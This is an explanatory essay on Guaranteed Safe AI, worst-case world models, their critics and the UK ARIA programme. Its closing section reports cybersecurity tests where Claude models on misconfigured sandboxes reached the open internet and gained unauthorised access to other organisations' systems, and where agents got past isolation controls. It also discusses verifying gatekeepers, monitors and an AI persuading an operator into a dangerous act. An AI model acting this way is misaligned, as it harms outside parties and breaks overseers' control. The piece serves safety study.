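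If physics or law limits an uncontrolled choice, the proof can cover every choice within that limit. Physical limits are stronger, because a driver can exceed the speed limit but cannot brake harder than the tyres allow. A legal limit is therefore a reasonable bound on ordinary drivers, whose rate of violations can be measured, but not on criminals.

A safety case can rely on an average error rate if each failure does little damage and the developers can correct the system before the damage adds up. Otherwise the case has to limit the chance of even one failure.

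The answers for some typical choices might look like this:

| Uncontrolled choice | Can adapt? | Bounded? | Can be undone? | Suitable assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question to a film-recommendation chatbot | Yes | No | Yes | Average error rate, with regular retraining |
| Person standing in a robot's charging lane | Yes | Partly | Yes | Person moves eventually |
| Braking of the car ahead | Slightly | Yes, by tyre grip | No | Adversarial within the bound |
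| Radar failure in fog | No | No | No | Measured probabilities, including repeated failures |
| Email to an agent that can transfer money | Yes | No | Often not | None that permits a useful proof |

In the last row, an attacker can write anything, can learn from failed attempts, and may move the money beyond recovery. No realistic assumption about the email makes this system provably safe, so the designer has to change the system. A transfer limit of $50 a day, enforced by the bank rather than the agent, keeps the worst outcome small even though the attacker can still write anything. The designer could instead require a person to approve each transfer, but that person's decision is another uncontrolled choice, and an attacker can adapt to it too, for example by sending the fraudulent request late on a Friday afternoon.

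## Whether a worst-case model of the world can be built

The worst-case proofs for cars and aircraft all assumed limits, such as the hardest braking that tyres allow or the greatest acceleration of an intruder. Whoever writes an environment model has to include such limits and give evidence that the real surroundings stay within them. This is manageable for two aircraft in flight but much harder for an AI system whose output people read and act on, because the model has to cover whatever those people might do next.

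### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name Guaranteed Safe AI for a family of approaches that share three parts. A world model predicts what would follow from each possible output of the AI, a safety specification defines which consequences are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification in the world model. Ideally the evidence is a proof, but it can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation. The verifier can check an output without considering how the AI produced it, so a guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand the AI's neural network.

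Proponents draw part of their case from the history of engineering. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures eventually brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Testing alone has a poorer record with AI. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. The comparison with bridges is limited, however, because some users deliberately look for weaknesses in AI systems, while bridge traffic does not.

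Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on six levels by how much safety each would give if built. The last column of the table lists the main difficulty with each.

| Level | World model | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the AI's design | Nobody can list the assumptions |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | Its errors are hard to find |
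| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against known scientific models | The tests cover only what people already know |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts may share a blind spot |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physics | The computation is immense |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Few useful specifications do |

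At Level 4, a model is "sound" if it allows for everything the physical system can do. Level 5 is the most extreme adversarial assumption possible. It suits claims about the output alone, such as "the program never requests a speed above 0.5 m/s", because their truth doesn't depend on what the world is like. But "nobody gets hurt" can't hold in every possible world, since in some of them a gas main explodes regardless of what the AI does.

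One system can mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a developer might treat sensors at Level 5 but would have to accept less rigour for social phenomena. The taxiing aircraft showed the drawback of treating sensors this way, because its controller was unsafe against arbitrary estimates. Engineers can write the model by hand for an aircraft controller, but perhaps not for human users, the economy or an ecosystem. For those, a language model might write a probabilistic program that experts can read and correct. Learned models tend to make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations, so the verifier should consider many candidate models instead of one.

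### People as a set of behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to model human behaviour without predicting it accurately. The world model assigns each person a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to prove that the specification holds for every combination. Each behaviour is a strategy that may involve chance, such as "crosses without looking one time in ten". Five people with ten possible behaviours each produce 100,000 combinations, but the verifier needn't check them one by one if it can reason from a limit they share, such as a top walking speed.

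The adversarial reading treats a human choice as any member of a set of possible actions. This makes the modeller's job easier in one respect, because the set only has to include what people actually do, and the modeller needn't know which action they will choose. Similarly, a model in which a room's temperature stays below 50 degrees is correct if the room never gets hotter, even though it can't predict tomorrow's temperature. Supporters of the approach rely heavily on this difference between being correct and being exact.

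### A small error at every step

No one expects a world model to be perfect, so the guarantee has to allow for its errors. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI provably meets the specification in the model over n steps, then in the real world it meets the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is 0.0001, which would be remarkably low for a model of people. The guarantee is 0.99 after 100 steps, but after 10,000 steps it falls to 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A system that takes one step per second reaches 10,000 steps in under three hours. To keep the guarantee at 0.99 for that long, ε would have to be about one in a million.

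The result is a lower limit, and the real system may do much better, since many errors in a model are harmless. The formula is valid if "wrong with probability ε" means that ε limits the chance of an error at each step *given that none has happened so far*. A limit on the average error rate is not enough. Suppose that at one unpredictable moment in every run of 10,000 steps, a maintenance worker does something the model doesn't include. The average error rate is 0.0001 per step, yet the chance of a run without an error is zero.

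A developer also needs evidence for the value of ε. To be 95% confident that ε is at most 0.0001, the developer needs about 30,000 independent steps without an error, or about three million if the limit is 0.000001. Those steps must also resemble the ones the AI will choose later. That is doubtful if the AI plans by searching, because searching leads it to errors in the model far more often than chance would.

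Running the system for only 100 steps at a time helps only if people use the time between runs to correct the model or undo damage. The guarantee for each run is 0.99, but a hundred runs total 10,000 steps, so the guarantee that all of them go well is again 0.37.

### The critics' case

The broadest objection is that proofs are about symbols, and somebody still has to connect the symbols to the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check for bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the check didn't cover the physical landing or a short circuit in the computer. Critics are sceptical partly because nobody has proved that a drone will never hurt anyone, even though such a proof would be worth a great deal of money. They add that the worst dangers from AI involve human bodies, minds and societies. Predicting exactly how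 a new virus affects a person might require simulating the entire body, starting from measurements that nobody can yet take.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular software-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks many papers overclaim. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that the three-part design only moves the problem of showing that an AI is safe into the world model, because the developer then has to convince everyone that this model matches the world closely enough. He would prefer people to spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

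He is right about where the problem moves, though moving it may still be worthwhile. A threat model is also a model of the world, usually an informal one, and it contains only the dangers that somebody thought of. A wide enough set of behaviours includes others as well. For example, if a proof about a firewall covers every possible message, it covers attacks that nobody has listed. Where no such set is available, his advice seems better than waiting for one.

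Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 units. The objection is a good argument against trying to prove the network itself safe, but it is weaker if the verifier checks each output and treats the network as an adversary.

Human psychology poses the hardest challenge. Critics have asked supporters to sketch a sound over-approximation of it (a model that includes every way people could behave), or a specification that would prevent an AI from exploiting it.

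### Too wide or too narrow

A worst-case model of the world is difficult to build, as an invented example shows. An AI recommends a chlorine dose for a town's water supply, and a human operator reads the recommendation and sets the pump. A chlorine level above 4 milligrams per litre counts as harm. The verifier approves a recommendation only if none of the operator behaviours included in the model leads to harm.

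| What the operator may do | Recommendations that pass | What needs evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set any dose | None | Nothing about the operator |
| Stay within 0.5 mg/l of the recommendation | Up to 3.5 mg/l | Operators never stray further |
| Set any dose, but the pump stops at 4 mg/l | All | The pump's limit works |

The set in the first row is certainly sound, since it leaves out no dose, but it is useless. The operator might set 40 mg/l after any message or after none, so neither sending a message nor staying silent can be proved safe.

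The second row allows useful recommendations, but somebody has to show that no operator ever types 35 instead of 3.5. Years of logs could provide evidence about typing errors, but not about new kinds of message, such as a persuasive explanation that the meter is faulty and reads ten times too high. An AI that chooses its own words can produce such messages, and the assumption is weakest for them.

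In the third row, a physical limit replaces the assumption about the operator. This is often the best engineering, but the guarantee now comes from the pump and would be the same with any AI or none. It also covers only chlorine, so any other action the operator could take after reading a message, such as opening a valve or ignoring an alarm, would need its own limit.

Comparing the AI's output with silence is informative only after somebody has narrowed the set of strategies the operator might follow. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, mentions specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. If the operator may set any dose, the worst outcome after silence is as bad as the worst outcome after a message, so comparing the two worst cases passes every message, including one that urges the operator to poison the town. The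 verifier could instead hold the operator's strategy fixed and compare its outcomes after silence and after the message. But the set then includes an operator who behaves safely after silence and dangerously after any message, so every message fails.

A perception contract, which bounds a sensor's error, raises a milder form of the same problem, because engineers can photograph a taxiway in many kinds of weather and the taxiway doesn't react to what the AI writes.

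### Which objections the replies meet

The strongest reply to the critics is that a safety model doesn't have to be exact. This largely answers their demand for perfect simulations and complete measurements. To show that a virus cannot infect people, for instance, a laboratory could check whether any of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, and reject every sequence for which it couldn't rule this out. It wouldn't have to simulate an illness. Because the check is an over-approximation, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that verifying synthetic DNA as safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The narrower check requires much less, but it still depends on reliable knowledge of how proteins interact, and it doesn't cover harm that begins without an infection.

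Supporters also point out that engineers can monitor the system and switch to a backup when observations depart from the model. The monitor tests the proof's assumptions, not its derivation, as it did for the robot in the corridor, so some critics are unfair to call this inconsistent on the grounds that a real guarantee wouldn't need a monitor. Monitoring helps less when the harm is done before anyone notices a departure. For example, if an AI talks an operator into a dangerous act, that act may be the first unusual observation.

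Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This partly answers Hatfield-Dodds, since people can inspect a written assumption and look for evidence against it, but writing an assumption down doesn't make it easier to establish. They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But a plan needs only one route that works, so a model accurate enough for planning may not cover every route to harm, as a safety model must.

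Supporters mostly concede the objection about human psychology, and accept that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. They recommend it for power grids, supply chains and similar systems, where individual choices average out. Suppose a million households each use between 0 and 10 kilowatts. The worst case is 10 gigawatts. If each household uses 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt, and all decide independently, the total will almost always be within a few megawatts of 1 gigawatt, which is a narrow enough range for a grid operator to work with. The households' choices are no longer independent if the AI also sets the price of electricity, because they may all react to the same price at the same moment.

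This narrower scope makes the proposal more credible but less important. The case for requiring guarantees is strongest for AI that could manipulate people, but the argument that they are achievable is based on power grids and supply chains. Many narrow applications might still add up to a lot of protection, especially if they secure critical infrastructure.

Another suggestion is to limit what the AI can express, so that nobody has to model its readers in detail. If the verifier accepts an answer only with a proof that it is the one correct answer, the AI can only give that answer or decline, which limits its influence to one bit per question. Over a thousand questions, that still allows up to 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text, which isn't negligible. The method also doesn't apply to many tasks that people want from AI, such as drafting a letter, because they have no unique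 correct answer.

### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with £59 million. Its programme, also called Safeguarded AI, has run since mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Ammann recounts that the original plan was to use frontier AI under mathematical guarantees in businesses and safety-critical settings. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

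Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Ordinary models would soon have many of the skills that the programme had planned to pay a team to train into specialised AI. That training no longer seemed worthwhile, so ARIA moved its £18 million into tools for writing and checking formal models. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

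According to the web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, as of 2026 the agency has dropped a planned second call for projects that combine software with physical systems, but existing projects will run to completion. Eight new projects, sharing £22 million, will test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use. Ammann has become director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser.

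Cybersecurity also has an environment that is much easier to model. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall. A message arriving at a firewall is a string of bits, and a proof can cover every string without modelling who sent it or why. There is good evidence that such proofs hold up in practice. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the firewall model does not include an attacker who persuades an employee to change the firewall's settings.

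ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so the change isn't an admission that broader models are impossible. ARIA's *Funded projects* still includes the aim of soundly over-approximating a wide range of domains, and it lists active work on certifying AI agents in the world. A model can take a lot of effort to build. For one existing project, on medicine supply chains, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of supply chain processes. So far, the programme hasn't produced the kind of model of individual human behaviour that critics asked for.

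### When proofs become cheap

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that formal proofs were often hard to produce even for fairly simple programs. AI has since greatly reduced the labour involved. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof ran to about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents under human direction took 24 days to write about 43.1 million lines of code in Lean, a formal language that lets software check a proof line by line.

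The AI company Anthropic had already used its model Claude to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). By November, a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them, and their version was one-seventh as long. The agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier work (Martin, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026).

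A computer can check that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement of Axiom's theorem relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification of finite simple groups. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded.

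A successful safety proof is much weaker evidence that the theorem was stated correctly than a successful proof in mathematics. A false version of Fermat's theorem has no proof, so someone who tries to prove it will find the mistake. If a modeller forgets something that an operator might do, the safety theorem becomes easier to prove, and the proof doesn't reveal the omission. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit.

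AI can help with the audit by suggesting behaviours that the modeller overlooked. Formalising an argument also exposes gaps in it. Axiom's project turned up 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that its team had to resolve. But the agents in that project worked to a fixed standard, since Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. No program can compare a list of human behaviours with everything that people might do, so even a large number of AI suggestions gives no assurance that the list is complete. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other mathematicians express a related worry about their own field. They call AI remarkably good at proving theorems, but warn that formalising everything as quickly as possible could do lasting damage.

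### Sandboxes that were not isolated

A sealed-off computer should be one of the easiest environments to model. If a sandbox has no connection to the outside, nothing an AI does inside it can reach anyone else's computer, however hostile the AI is. The proof assumes only that no connection exists, so it doesn't need a model of psychology.

That assumption failed in four cybersecurity tests of Claude models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. They gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had likewise got past controls meant to isolate them. (In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, the testers had given Claude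 internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, so isolation was not the assumption that failed there.)

Anthropic notified the affected parties and changed its security practices. It also had to find out how often the assumption had been false. It first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. This search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had access, and one of them contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of these for review by Claude, which found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

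A safety case could have estimated the chance of a misconfigured sandbox, but the estimate would have been easy to get wrong because the same outside partner had built the environments for all four tests. Suppose one environment in a thousand is misconfigured so that it can reach outside addresses, and a developer runs 1,000 tests. If each test has its own independently built environment, the chance that at least one has outside access is about 63%, and about one test will be affected on average. If all the tests share one environment, the chance is only 0.1%, but a single mistake affects all 1,000 tests. An engineer can reduce both risks by trying to reach an outside address from within the sandbox before each test begins.
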